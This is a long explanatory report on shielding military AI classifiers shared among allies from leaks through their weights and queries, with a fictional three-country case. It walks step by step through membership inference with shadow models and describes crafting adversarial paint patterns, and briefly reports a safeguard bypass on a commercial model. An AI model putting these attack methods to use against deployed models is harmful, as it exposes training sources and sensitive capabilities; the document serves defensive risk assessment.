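# Protecting military AI models shared with coalition partners from leakage through weights and queries

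## What allies share when they share a model

Allied armed forces have begun to share trained AI models, which are software that has learned from examples to recognize, for instance, vehicles in drone video or submarines in sonar recordings. A trained model carries traces of its training data. A country that shares one (the owner) can therefore reveal information it meant to withhold from its ally (the partner), and an enemy who gains access to the partner's copy may be able to extract that information too.

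One such exchange took place in April 2023 on Salisbury Plain in southern England. It was part of AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, whose "Pillar II" covers advanced military technology. The British defence ministry's research laboratory, Dstl, organised the trial, and more than 70 service personnel, officials and contractors took part. Drones and ground vehicles from the three countries worked as one swarm to detect and track military targets. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* (2023), the event had two world firsts: the teams retrained models while the aircraft were in flight, and the three countries interchanged AI models. The teams had developed the models jointly and flew them on different national drones. When new targets came up, they updated the models and shared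 the new versions across the coalition. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023) also reports that the partners interchanged models and used them on their aircraft. Neither account covers who could open the model files, what data had gone into them, or what happened to the copies afterwards.

The exchanges have since reached crewed aircraft. In December 2023, Dstl (2023) reported that British algorithms had processed data aboard US maritime patrol aircraft for the first time. The UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials* describes a US-hosted exercise in 2024 where a joint AUKUS team retrained models and loaded them onto drones from all three countries. Kimberly Sablon, a Pentagon official quoted in GPS World's *AUKUS conducts trials for autonomous AI enabled sensing systems*, said each nation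 used to train its own models on its own data for its own platforms, but the three could now use any combination of datasets, models and platforms. By July 2025, an Australian P-8A patrol aircraft was running jointly developed algorithms on data from all three countries' sonobuoys, the floating sonar sensors that aircraft drop to find submarines. The benefit, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Capability achievements*, is finding and identifying submarines faster than human operators could alone.

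It is hard to tell how much of this is in routine use. According to a later UK government account, AUKUS ministers said in December 2023 that they intended to bring the shared AI technologies into national programmes during 2024. In mid-2026 David Nockels, who runs Pillar II for Australia, rejected the charge that it had delivered nothing, and explained in the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS (Advanced Capabilities) Webinar* (2026) that much of the work is classified. Bryce Barros is less satisfied, and his brief for the Australian think tank ASPI, *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), warns that successful experiments do not by themselves give soldiers anything to use. Sharing is still expanding. In August 2026 Britain signed a deal for access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, a store of battlefield data for training models, and in September the UK Prime Minister's Office's *Prime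 Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026) announced a new defence AI partnership with the United States.

### How data becomes weights

Conventional software follows rules that a programmer wrote. *The JAPCC AI Handbook*, a guide for NATO commanders, stresses that modern AI systems draw their abilities from data instead (Chochtoulas, Nayyar and colleagues, 2026). A shared model therefore still contains, in a sense, the data used to train it.

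Take a classifier, a model that sorts images into types. To a computer an image is a grid of numbers. The model multiplies those numbers by its weights, adds up the results, and passes the sums through further layers of the same kind, until it arrives at one score for each type it knows. At the start the weights are random and the scores are worthless. Training then repeats a short cycle. The computer shows the model an image whose type a person has already labelled, measures how far the scores are from the right answer (a number called the loss, L), and works out by calculus whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss. It then moves every weight w a small step in the helpful direction:

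w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The fraction is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. After many passes through the training set, the model also works on images that were not in it. The owner can now delete the training images and the model will run just as well. But every image has changed the weights a little, and some of those changes can still be detected, which is the starting point for all the leaks in the coming sections.

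Inference means running the finished model on a new input, such as an image, to produce scores. The weights don't change. Fine-tuning resumes training from the existing weights with a smaller set of new examples. This takes far less computation than starting again, and is presumably how the AUKUS teams added targets in flight. It also sends information in both directions, because a partner that fine-tunes a borrowed model on its own pictures and returns it gives the owner traces of its data.

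### Query access and weight access

A partner with weight access has a file containing the model's weights. It can run the model as often as it likes, including on a drone with no radio link. It can also inspect the model's activations, compute gradients, fine-tune the model for another purpose, or copy the file to somebody else. The owner can't see any of this and has no reliable way to get the file back.

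Under query access, the model stays on the owner's machines. The partner sends an image over a network and gets an answer, and the owner decides whether that answer includes every score, the top score, or only the name of the most likely type. The owner can also count, record and refuse queries, or switch the service off. But the partner has no model when the link is jammed or out of range, and the owner learns what the partner is looking at, which some partners will mind very much. Query access can also still leak the model's abilities, because a partner with enough answers can train an imitation of it, a technique called model extraction.

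Intermediate arrangements exist, such as giving the partner sealed hardware that runs the model without exposing its weights. Their value depends on how well the seal holds, because if it fails, the partner has access to the weights regardless of what the agreement says.

### What an owner may want to hide

The smallest secret a shared model can leak is a single training record. Suppose a foreign air force suspects that somebody is leaking photographs from its maintenance hangars. If it can test whether one of those photographs was in the training set (membership inference), it can confirm the leak and narrow its search for the person responsible, without recovering the photograph itself. A language model can also repeat passages of its training text word for word.

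A shared model can also reveal facts about its training set as a whole. The types a classifier can identify show what its owner has managed to observe, and perhaps what the owner worries about. A model that reliably separates two variants of the same fighter suggests that the owner has good images of both. Unusually good performance on infrared images points to an infrared sensor, and accuracy that drops outside one region or season hints at where and when the data was collected. A sonar classifier can similarly indicate whose submarines the owner has recorded, and how clearly.

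Intelligence services have long handled this problem by sharing finished reports without the technical detail. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, explains that AI makes this harder because training needs raw data in bulk. That data can include the spectral signatures in an image file, which expose what a country's sensors can and cannot do. A trained model is an awkward case because it looks like a finished product, and an official might well approve it for sharing as one, even though it was made directly from the raw data.

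The weights and the design are valuable in themselves because producing them took data collection, labelling and computing time. Whoever holds them can also put them to uses the owner never agreed to. The article cites a precedent from ordinary intelligence sharing, in which Turkey may have used information it received for operations against Islamic State to target Kurdish forces in northern Syria. A new user could misuse a target classifier in the same way, and could add targets by fine-tuning it.

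The last thing allies share is the model's weaknesses, which are probably what an enemy wants most. Every classifier confuses certain types and does badly in certain conditions. An enemy who can only watch the real system in action gets few chances to find these weaknesses, and each attempt risks losing an aircraft or revealing the trick. With a copy of the model, the same enemy can try thousands of paint schemes, decoys and approach angles in an afternoon, unseen. The enemy can also adapt the calculation used in training to reduce the model's error by changing its weights, and use it to find changes to an image's pixels that increase the error. This can produce a pattern that makes a bomber score as an airliner, and the enemy needs to paint only that one. The pattern may still fail against the original in rain or at long range, but testing on the copy lets the enemy make most of the failed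 attempts without risking an aircraft or exposing the trick.

### Four kinds of recipient

How much this matters depends on who has access to the model, and "an ally" is too broad a description to plan around.

A partner that uses the model for the agreed purpose and does not probe it can still lose the model. A drone that runs the model on board carries the weights with it, and they end up wherever the drone lands if it crashes or an enemy shoots it down.

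A curious partner also does the job it agreed to do, but it studies the model it has received. Its engineers may want to know how the owner's sensors perform or whether the owner has been collecting intelligence on the partner too. The owner may see no sign of this. A promise from such a partner gives little protection unless the owner can check that it is being kept, and the owner mostly cannot do so when the partner has the weights.

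Some loyal partners have an enemy inside their networks. During the Vietnam War, the United States withheld intelligence from South Vietnam because officials feared that communist sympathisers in the South Vietnamese services would pass it on. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* adds that members of an alliance protect their networks to different standards, and that rivals may target whichever is easiest to enter. The article makes this point about poisoned training data, but it also applies to stolen weights, since a file held by three countries is only as safe as the least secure copy. AUKUS has faced this problem in practice. The Australian Department of Defence named cyber security as one of the more pressing barriers to industrial cooperation, and the three countries were still working on accreditation in mid-2026.

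The fourth recipient is the partner that later leaves. Coalitions are often temporary by design and tend to last only as long as the mission. More than three dozen countries joined the one that invaded Iraq in 2003. When a partner may leave, how long a secret must be kept matters as much as how much is shared. The owner can close a departing partner's account the day it leaves, but the partner keeps what it has learned, and a copy of the weights continues to work for years.

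The categories overlap, and a government can be wrong about which kind of partner it has. An infiltrated partner usually does not know it. It is sensible for an owner to choose safeguards for the worst recipient it considers likely, with some allowance for misjudgment. Contracts and end-use promises bind the faithful partner and may restrain the curious one, but they do not stop an intruder.

### Why allies share anyway

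In 2023 the British ministry made the standard case for sharing models rather than keeping them at home. It said that sharing AI and its underlying data gives the three militaries access to the best available, avoids duplicated work and keeps them able to operate together. The strongest part of this case is the data. A model trained on one country's pictures tends to do worst on whatever those pictures rarely show, and allies look at different parts of the world. Bogdanov (2023), in *On Collaborative Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Operations Between Allies*, a report from an Estonian security company, argues that pooled data makes a model fit every contributor's circumstances and reduces its bias. He also notes that allies have very unequal resources. Many will never build a good aircraft classifier themselves, so they will only have one if it is shared.

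Withholding a model also hurts its owner. In NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo, many members had few precision-guided weapons and little training with them, so a handful of allies had to carry the campaign. The comparison between weapons and software is loose, but an alliance in which two members can sort sonar data by machine and the rest do it by ear would divide its work in much the same way. Another danger, according to *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021), is that countries that build AI on different legal and doctrinal assumptions may field systems their partners cannot use, and that this failure to work together then wears down political trust. The Five Eyes countries (the AUKUS three with Canada and New Zealand) set a precedent for accepting the risk of sharing when they shared data for Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to analyse drone video by machine.

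There is little evidence for the benefits of sharing, and most of it comes from the governments doing the sharing. They report what their trials achieved for the first time but give no accuracy figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much better a joint model performs than a national one. The case for sharing is plausible and, for smaller allies, hard to dispute, but nobody has published an estimate of the benefit that a model's owner could weigh against the risk of a leak.

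### An invented example: countries A, B and C

The following case is fictional, and later sections return to it so that the safeguards have something definite to act on.

Country A owns a classifier that recognises 70 types of aircraft. Ten of the types are sensitive because A does not want others to know it can recognise them. The model has 25.6 million weights. At 32 bits each, they fill a file of about 102 megabytes, which would take under a minute and a half to send over a 10-megabit-per-second link. A trained the model on 100,000 images, of which 4,000 came from an infrared sensor whose existence is secret.

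The file has room for 256 weights per training image, or about one kilobyte. A small colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels takes up roughly 150 kilobytes before compression, so the weights cannot be an archive of the training set. They could still reveal sensitive facts that take only one bit to record, such as whether a particular image was in the set or whether A has an infrared sensor at all. The secret images make up only 4 per cent of the total, but they may be most of what A knows about certain aircraft at night.

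Two countries have asked for the model. Ally B has a treaty with A and wants to run the classifier offline on its drones, over territory where the enemy jams radio links. The drones would have to carry the weights, either in sealed hardware or unprotected, and sooner or later one would be lost. A trusts B's government but is less sure that its networks are secure.

Partner C has joined for one operation and wants to use the model over a network until the operation ends. The weights can stay in A's data centre, where A can monitor every query and cut the connection on the last day. But C has no treaty with A, and its interests may be different in two years. C will also keep any answers it saves during the operation.

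## Deciding what a partner may learn

When B and C ask for the classifier, A's officials will probably start from the rules they already use for classified documents. Most of those rules depend on someone being able to read the material before releasing it.

### How release works for documents

A document's classification level reflects how much damage its disclosure would do. In the United States the levels are CONFIDENTIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET. A reader needs a clearance at least that high and a need to know, meaning that the reader's job requires the information. A release marking limits access by country. Cleared Australians and Britons may read a US document marked "REL TO USA, AUS, GBR", but Canadians may not. Australia marks some material AUSTEO (Australian Eyes Only), which restricts it to Australian personnel. US authors normally mark each paragraph as well as the whole document,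 so an official can cut the paragraphs a partner may not see and release the rest.

The US Department of Defense directive *Disclosure of Classified Military Information to Foreign Governments and International Organizations* (1992), still on the Pentagon's website in 2025, sets five criteria for releasing classified military information to a foreign government. The release must fit US foreign policy towards the recipient. If the information leaks, the leak must not put US military technology at unreasonable risk, whoever the intended recipient is. The recipient must protect the information about as well as the United States does, and the United States must gain at least as much as it gives. Officials may release only the information needed for the stated purpose. For example, a country that buys a radar gets the information to operate and maintain it, but not the know-how to produce it.

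The country that produced the information also keeps some control over who else receives it, which officials call originator control. Under the directive, a recipient may not pass the information to a third country, or even acknowledge having it, without written permission from the US agency it came from. US officials likewise may not release what a foreign government gave them without its written consent, or information that several countries have combined unless all of them agree. A jointly trained AUKUS model looks very much like combined information, and if it is, each of the three governments can veto sharing it with a fourth user.

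The rules loosen in combat. A senior US commander may disclose information up to TOP SECRET to an ally in the same fight when the operation requires it, and Washington decides on any limits afterwards. That is tolerable for a report that will be out of date in a week, but later limits can't recover model weights that the ally already has.

In practice, disclosure decisions depend heavily on precedent. A disclosure officer who receives a request first looks for a policy or an earlier decision that covers similar technology, according to *Technology Release and Foreign Disclosure* (2026), a study by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. This search can take from a few days to a year. One official estimated that over 70 per cent of cases continue existing sales, including updates to technology the partner already has, and go through on the basis of precedent. If there is no precedent, specialists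 in fields such as stealth, secure communications and night vision may review the request, and any of them can block it.

A retrained model looks like an update, so an officer could approve it on precedent even though the new training data contained a new secret. But a full review of every version would be too slow for in-flight retraining of the kind AUKUS has tried. A workable compromise is for A's disclosure authority to list in advance the aircraft types, sensors and regions that an update may include, and let staff release any version that stays within the list. US officials already delegate in a similar way, through letters that tell subordinate commands what they may disclose.

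Allies have complained for years that this process is slow. NATO JALLC (2025), the alliance's lessons-learned centre, found in a study of air and space operations that overly restrictive NATO and national policies delay or block information sharing. GAO reports that the Pentagon had completed 26 of 33 planned reforms to its own process by May 2026. None of the specialised reviews that GAO names as examples is for AI models.

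### Why a model fits badly

Every training image adjusted the same weights, so A cannot delete just what the infrared images contributed. A reviewer cannot read the file to see what it reveals, either. B and C can also keep giving the model new images and learn something from each answer, whereas a document's contents are fixed.

A model trained on data from several sources is most like a written summary of several documents. ClearanceJobs, a careers site for people with security clearances, gives the example of an analyst who paraphrases a few sentences from a TOP SECRET document in a paper that is otherwise SECRET or unclassified. The whole paper becomes TOP SECRET. The analyst can delete those sentences and check that they are gone, but removing what a model learned from a source requires retraining the model.

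No government appears to have published a rule for marking weights trained on classified data. The closest US document is a notice from ISOO (2026), the office that oversees the American classification system. It bars staff from entering classified information into an AI system that is connected to the internet or to any environment not accredited for such material. It also advises agencies to consult their security and technology officers before allowing classified information on any AI system, but it does not cover how to mark a model trained on that information. US intelligence agencies have interim guidance on fine-tuning general-purpose models with data they have collected, but the conditions described in *Interim Guidance on Foundation AI models issued by the Intelligence Community* concern whether an agency may use the data, not how it should mark the resulting model. Everforth ECS's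 *Securing Sensitive AI* states that models inherit the classification of their training data, but it is a vendor's blog post and is not binding.

The gap is about to matter more. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* (March 2026) relays an MIT Technology Review report that cites a US defence official. Commercial language models already answer questions about classified material on military networks, but they do not learn from it. Under the plan, companies such as OpenAI and xAI would train military versions on that material in accredited data centres, after a trial on unclassified data such as commercial satellite images. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and only company staff with a clearance would see it, in rare cases. The report does not mention what marking the trained weights would carry or whether an ally could ever receive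 them.

### Three possible rules, tried on A's classifier

Suppose A has cleared its 96,000 ordinary images for B but not for C, and keeps the 4,000 infrared images to itself.

The inheritance rule treats a model like the analyst's summary. The model takes the highest classification level among its sources, and only countries cleared for every source may have it. If Rᵢ is the set of countries that may see image i, then

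R(model) = R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ

For A's classifier, the result is A alone. A single infrared image would have had the same effect as 4,000, and adding data can only shrink the set. A clerk can apply the rule without knowing anything about attacks on models, and it will hold up against attacks that nobody has invented yet. But it can let a secret through. Suppose A drops the infrared images and retrains on the rest. The model can now go to B under the rule, although it still recognises the ten sensitive types, perhaps because it learned them from pictures that anybody could have taken at an air show. A wants to hide its ability to tell these aircraft apart, and no single picture reveals that. US rules for documents deal with a similar problem by letting officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items.

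Under the extraction rule, A would mark the model according to what a recipient could extract from it. A precedent is the 1992 directive, under which military equipment counts as classified if operating or testing it may reveal classified information. A's own specialists would attack the classifier, and A might reach different verdicts for weights and queries. The present model fails either way, because its accuracy on infrared pictures reveals the sensor without any attack. The rule's weakness is that a failed attack shows only that one team failed with the methods of the day. Researchers have extracted enough from weights to make a later success a serious worry, and a copy lost with one of B's drones could sit in an enemy laboratory for ten years. A pass is therefore a much better reason to allow queries than to hand over weights, because A can end query access when a better attack appears.

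Under the capability rule, A judges a model by what it allows its holder to do, as an exporter would judge a radar, regardless of where the model came from. Recognising the 60 ordinary types helps B and gives little away, but recognising the other ten gives away a good deal, so A does not share a 70-type classifier even if every training picture came from a magazine. The rule does not catch a photograph from inside a foreign hangar that adds nothing measurable to accuracy but could expose the person who took it. It is also hard to apply to weights, since B can fine-tune the model to do things A never assessed.

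Applied to giving B the weights of four possible versions, the rules come out as follows.

| Version of the classifier | Inheritance rule | Extraction rule | Capability rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 types, all images | No | No: infrared accuracy points to the sensor | No |
| 70 types, no infrared images | Yes | Depends on tests | No |
| 60 types, all images | No | No: infrared accuracy points to the sensor | Doubtful: it may work too well at night |
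| 60 types, no infrared images | Yes | Depends on tests | Yes |

Each rule misses something that another catches, so A should require all three before it shares weights. Requiring all three before C can query a model would be too strict, because C is not allowed to see even the ordinary images and the inheritance rule would block every answer from every version. Intelligence services already share finished reports, and an answer such as "transport aircraft, type 12" is close to a very short report. A can therefore reasonably let C query a model whose weights C is not allowed to hold, provided the extraction and capability rules are satisfied.

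### Whether a marking can control a capability

*Why “Australian AIs only” is harder than it sounds*, published by the Australian think tank the Lowy Institute in September 2026, casts doubt on efforts to decide what a partner may learn. Suppose Australia improves a defence model with years of AUSTEO (Australian Eyes Only) intelligence. The original files remain easy to classify and control, but the model may have become better at identifying an adversary's submarine, and it is unclear whether AUSTEO covers that improvement. The article concludes that a marking can follow a secret but cannot settle who controls the capabilities a model gained by learning it.

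Australia can easily mark the weights file AUSTEO and refuse to release it. The harder problem is that the capability may depend on things Australia does not own. The article imagines an American base model, fine-tuned on Australian data and running on Australian servers, with updates from the American company and all of it subject to US law. Suppliers also retire models quickly, so Australia could negotiate perfect access to one and find six months later that the capability had moved to its successor. Marking the file does not protect against that. Country A is better placed because it trained its own classifier, but B will be in roughly Australia's position once its drones rely on A's updates.

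Addad, Blanchette and colleagues at Thales, the French defence company, write from a seller's perspective. In *Reconciling exports and sovereignty in the context of AI-enabled systems*, they argue that permission to share a model should be consistent with permission to share its training data. A trained model contains knowledge from that data, and the finished equipment is often worth more to a buyer than the raw data. So if a government has approved the equipment for export, they reason, the data used strictly to develop it may often be suitable for export too. They make an exception for details that do not help the model but would expose the sensor, or the place and time of a mission. The supplier must remove or anonymise these details before training.

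Thales relaxes the rule on the data to match the model. However, an official who starts with data that must not leave the country can use the same principle of consistency to keep the model at home, which is the inheritance rule. Thales also measures what the data is worth to the buyer, while A has to measure the harm its exposure would do. The hangar photograph is worth almost nothing to a buyer, but its exposure might get an informant killed. The infrared images don't fit neatly into the company's categories because they both improve the model and expose the sensor. Thales's argument is sound for ordinary pictures, which are most of what A has, but the company earns money from exports, and A should not extend the argument to the other 4,000.

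### What NATO's officials have asked for

Major General Paul Lynch, a British Royal Marine who directs intelligence policy at NATO, told a conference in Colorado in May 2026 that the alliance's frameworks were not ready for AI. Members have 32 national classification systems and, according to Military Times, share commercial satellite data mostly through exceptions and workarounds. Lynch wanted new classification guides and rules on releasability. Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* (2026) gives his example of how AI adds to the difficulty. Two allies each train a model on their own images, with their own labelling habits, and send a NATO commander contradictory reports. To choose between them, the commander needs to know whose model produced each report and what training data and assumptions were behind it. Lynch therefore asked for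 common documentation for AI models. ClearanceJobs reports that he also wanted sharing to become the default.

His request for documentation is reasonable but awkward, because a full account of A's training data would reveal the infrared sensor to B before anybody had run the model. US disclosure officers face the same problem with paper documents, and their rule is to remove references to documents the recipient may not have, where practical. A could do the same and describe only the data behind the version it releases. But a commander who then has to choose between A's report and B's may be relying on an incomplete account.

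Admiral Pierre Vandier, the French officer in charge of NATO's military transformation, spoke to reporters in Brussels on 25 November 2026. Adevărul's *NATO mizează pe inteligența artificială pentru a conecta sistemele de armament* reports him as saying that the alliance already has the technology but lacks the ability to share classified data at scale. An AFP report, Boursorama's *L'IA, qui bouleverse déjà la façon de faire la guerre*, says he called confidentiality the big problem in working with commercial cloud companies. His remedy was mostly technical. He said an ally need not share its whole "library", because AI can pick out the useful information, mask some of the rest and pass on only what the other side needs. That would help with documents, but somebody must still decide what the other side needs, and Vandier did not propose rules for that.

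### Export controls

Even when A's security officials agree to a release, export law may require a licence. In the United States, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover software directly related to military equipment, which would probably include a classifier built for a combat drone. Sending such software abroad electronically counts as an export, and British and EU law take the same approach to the goods they control. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department, which handles civilian technology with military uses, issued a rule that explicitly covered the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In May the department announced that it would rescind the rule before companies had to comply. A's classifier would need something like 10¹⁷ operations, about a billionth of the threshold, so the amount of computing is a poor guide to military sensitivity.

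Since September 2024, an exemption in the US arms regulations has let approved users in the AUKUS countries (Australia, Britain and the United States) exchange many controlled items without individual licences. Australia and Britain made matching changes. Technologies on an exclusion list still need licences. A classified model would also still have to pass foreign disclosure review, because the exemption doesn't declassify anything.

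The law is harder to apply to query access, because no software crosses a border. The US government controlled access anyway on 12 June 2026, when it ordered export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then the most advanced models of the US company Anthropic. Mythos is exceptionally good at exploiting security flaws, and Fable is a version with extra safeguards for public use. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the company had to suspend all use by foreign nationals, including those it employed, and that it switched both models off for its customers. The government acted after Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that similar ones worked on other public models.

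The government began easing the controls on 26 June, when it let some trusted US organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it dropped the licence requirement for both models, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on releases and report malicious activity. European allies had been asking for access to Mythos, which only a few countries, including Britain, had been able to evaluate at first. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, describes the allies' frustration as Washington alternated between restricting and widening access, and reports that they were building their own defence AI.

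The officials in this case judged the models by what users could do with them, which is the capability rule in practice. The episode also shows the drawback of query access for C. A wants to be able to cut C off, and C can now cite the eighteen days in June as a reason to ask for the weights.

### What anti-tamper policy adds

Governments that export weapons have long assumed that buyers, or enemies who capture the weapons, will take them apart. US anti-tamper policy begins with identifying "critical program information", the elements that give a weapon its technical advantage and whose loss would help somebody copy or counter it. Engineers choose protection for each element based on how exposed it will be and how much damage its loss would do. They might encrypt the software, or build a chip that erases itself when somebody opens the case. The policy's stated aim is to prevent or delay exploitation,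 though often only delay is realistic.

A can borrow the identification step mostly unchanged. The step is useful because it makes officials name the ten aircraft types and the infrared sensor as the things that need protection, instead of declaring the whole model sensitive. The protection methods are harder to carry over, because a missile designer can put the critical algorithm on one chip and guard it, while A's secrets are spread through the weights. A sealed case also doesn't hide what B can learn by using the classifier normally.

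Two practices from the 1992 directive also suit shared models. Officials can approve an item for release only as a finished, tested assembly, which is similar to A giving B the model inside sealed hardware. They also withhold information about a system's vulnerabilities until a sale is final, and then disclose only what the buyer needs to operate and maintain the equipment.

### A decision record for A, B and C

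US officials use a standard letter to set out what subordinates may and may not disclose, and A can adapt the format. A should do this before it promises anything, since the US rules forbid even hinting at a release that nobody has authorised. The record below covers a 60-type release version, trained without the infrared images, which A has yet to build. A will not share its present classifier.

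| Asset | Harm if learned | Permitted recipients | Form of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition of the 60 ordinary types | Low | A, B, C | B: on its drones. C: queries during the operation |
| Recognition of the ten sensitive types | Shows what A has observed; the aircraft's owners may disguise them | A | None |
| Infrared sensor and its 4,000 images | Exposes a secret sensor and invites countermeasures | A | None, including in documentation |
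| The other 96,000 images | Some may expose a source or a vantage point | A; B has clearance but no need | None |
| Weights of the release version | The holder can copy or fine-tune them, or rehearse attacks | A, B | B: sealed hardware only |
| Known weaknesses | An enemy can choose disguises and approach angles | A; named B staff, for limits that affect safe use | Written briefing without test data |
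| Answers to queries | C could train an imitation | A, C | C: name of the likeliest type, with a log and a cap on queries |

Neither partner may pass anything to another country without A's written permission. B must report a lost drone within a day. A must close C's accounts when the operation ends and assume that C has kept every answer. One named official must sign the record. The record lapses after a year, or sooner if A retrains the model on data outside the approved list or someone publishes an attack that A has not tested.

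## Testing what the weights reveal

Under the extraction rule, A's specialists attack the planned 60-type classifier before release, using the access each partner would have. For B they get the weights file, in case somebody breaks the seal on a drone's hardware, and for C they get only the answers C would receive. Addad and colleagues write that current checks for leaks rely on attacks like these and on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change a model, but concede that measuring the leakage is still a research problem.

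### Was this photograph in the training set?

Membership inference starts from a record that the attacker already has, such as the foreign air force's photographs of its own hangars.

The attack works because training lowers the loss on the training images, but improves the model on new images only as far as they resemble the old ones. A side view of an airliner on a runway looks like hundreds of others, so the model scores it well whether or not it trained on that picture. A dim shot through a hangar door looks like nothing else in the set, so training can lower the loss on it only by changing weights in ways that help with few other pictures. The model is then more confident about that shot than it would be if it hadn't trained on it. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, attacked image models that classified all their training pictures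 correctly but only 60 to 90 per cent of new ones. They also cite research suggesting that a model needs some of this memorisation to do well on rare cases, so A can't expect to train it away without losing some accuracy on them.

The crudest attack sets one loss limit for all pictures and labels every picture below it a training image. On a model trained on CIFAR-10, a public set of small photographs in ten categories, it was right 60 per cent of the time. But among the 1 per cent of pictures with the lowest loss, where its guesses should be most reliable, it was right only 48 per cent of the time, because easy pictures have a low loss even if the model wasn't trained on them.

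A better attack, the likelihood-ratio test of Carlini and colleagues, compares how confident the model should be about a particular picture if it had trained on that picture and if it had not. The tester can estimate both by training imitations of the target, known as shadow models.

1. Collect pictures like the owner's and train many models of the same design, each on a random half of the collection. Any given picture is then in the training set of half the models. Carlini and colleagues mostly used 256 of them.
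2. Show the picture to every shadow model and note p, the probability the model gives to the correct type. Convert it to φ = ln(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out the values that bunch up near 1 and gives them roughly the shape of a bell curve.
3. Fit one bell curve to the values from the models that trained on the picture, with mean μ_in and standard deviation σ_in, and another to the values from the models that didn't.
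4. Show the picture to the owner's model, compute φ, and divide the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second:

Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(φ; μ_out, σ_out²)

A ratio far above 1 is evidence that the owner trained on the picture. In an invented example, A's model gives the hangar photograph's correct type a probability of 0.995, so φ is 5.3. Shadow models that trained on the photograph have an average φ of 6 with a standard deviation of 1, and the others average 2 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The ratio is about 13. The runway picture also gets 0.995, but shadow models average 5.5 without it and 6 with it, both with a standard deviation of 1, so the ratio is 0.8. The same confidence is evidence of training on the hangar photograph but is little evidence either way for the runway picture. This is why fitting the threshold to each record greatly improves the attack,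 as *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) also stresses.

B could do all of this. Carlini and colleagues found that the attack works just as well when the shadow models train on entirely different pictures from the target model's, as long as the pictures are of the same kind, and B has its own aircraft photographs. A variant that needs less computing skips the shadow models trained on the picture being tested. It measures only how surprising the confidence of the owner's model would be if that model had not trained on the picture. At a low rate of false alarms, this variant found at most a fifth fewer training images than the full attack. B would not need much computing power either. At roughly 10¹⁷ operations per training run, training 256 copies of A's classifier would take about three days on a single processor doing 10¹⁴ operations a second.

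### Which score to look at

Researchers used to report how often, on average, an attack correctly guessed whether a record was in the training data. Carlini and colleagues argue that this average hides which attacks are harmful. Suppose one attack is always right about 0.1 per cent of people and guesses at random for the rest, while another is right 50.05 per cent of the time about anyone. Both have the same average, but only the first does any harm. They therefore measure the share of training records an attack finds (its true-positive rate) when it wrongly flags very few other records, for instance 0.1 per cent of them.

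Suppose the foreign air force has 1,000 hangar photographs and 20 of them reached A. An attack that is right 60 per cent of the time on both the leaked photographs and the rest flags 12 of the 20, but also 392 of the other 980, which is too many false matches for an investigator to use the list. Another attack flags 8.4 per cent of training images and 0.1 per cent of the rest, which gives one or two real leaks and about one mistake. Its average accuracy is only 54 per cent, but it flags few enough photographs for an investigator to ask who took each one.

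The likelihood-ratio test identified 8.4 per cent of the training images on CIFAR-10 and, at the same false-alarm rate, 27.6 per cent on a harder set with 100 categories. The single loss limit identified none on either set.

These results probably overstate the danger to a careful owner. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, repeated the attack on models trained with the usual precautions against overfitting, such as varying the images and switching off random parts of the network during training. On CIFAR-10, their attack found 10.3 per cent of training images in a model with few precautions, 2.7 per cent in one with more, and 0.5 per cent in one that had also started from weights trained on a large public image set. Guessing would have found 0.1 per cent. Accuracy on new images also rose, from 93.6 to 97.0 per cent,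 so A should take these precautions whatever else it does.

They also found a quick way to gauge leakage, by dividing a model's loss on new images by its loss on training images. This ratio was 71 for the leakiest model and 1.4 for the safest CIFAR-10 model. A can compute it in minutes, before training any shadow models. But the ratio is based on averages over the whole set, so a model with a low ratio could still leak information about an unusual photograph.

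Jebreel and Sánchez also test a harder case for the attacker, who normally can't see the owner's training set and has to set the threshold on shadow models. With the better-trained CIFAR-10 model, and one candidate in a hundred in the training set, about a third of the flagged images were false alarms, though this share varied widely between models. The flagged images also changed a good deal from one training run to the next, but a ranking by likelihood ratio was steadier. A knows its own training set and can set the threshold on the real model. This makes the attack look stronger than it would be in practice, but an owner should err in that direction. A should repeat the test over several runs and closely examine the images that repeatedly rank near the top, because the list from a single run will miss some of the exposed images.

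### The French challenge

In 2023 the French defence procurement agency, the Direction générale de l'armement (DGA), set a contest close to A's situation as part of CAID, a French conference on AI for defence. *AI Friendly Hacker* (Héliou, Morisse and colleagues, 2024), a conference abstract by members of the winning Thales team, describes the two tasks. Entrants received an "export" model, which the organisers had refined from a "sovereign" one after replacing certain sensitive aircraft families with new ones. In the first task, entrants had to sort 1,600 images into those used for training and those not. In the second, they had to work out from the weights which of a given set of aircraft families the sovereign model had been trained on.

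Thales' *French MoD challenge*, the company's announcement of its win, explains why an owner might want such a model. A drone learns to recognise its own side's aircraft as friendly, and the owner then erases them so that nobody can extract them from a lost drone. (The example has a flaw, since a drone that had really forgotten those aircraft could no longer tell that they were friendly.)

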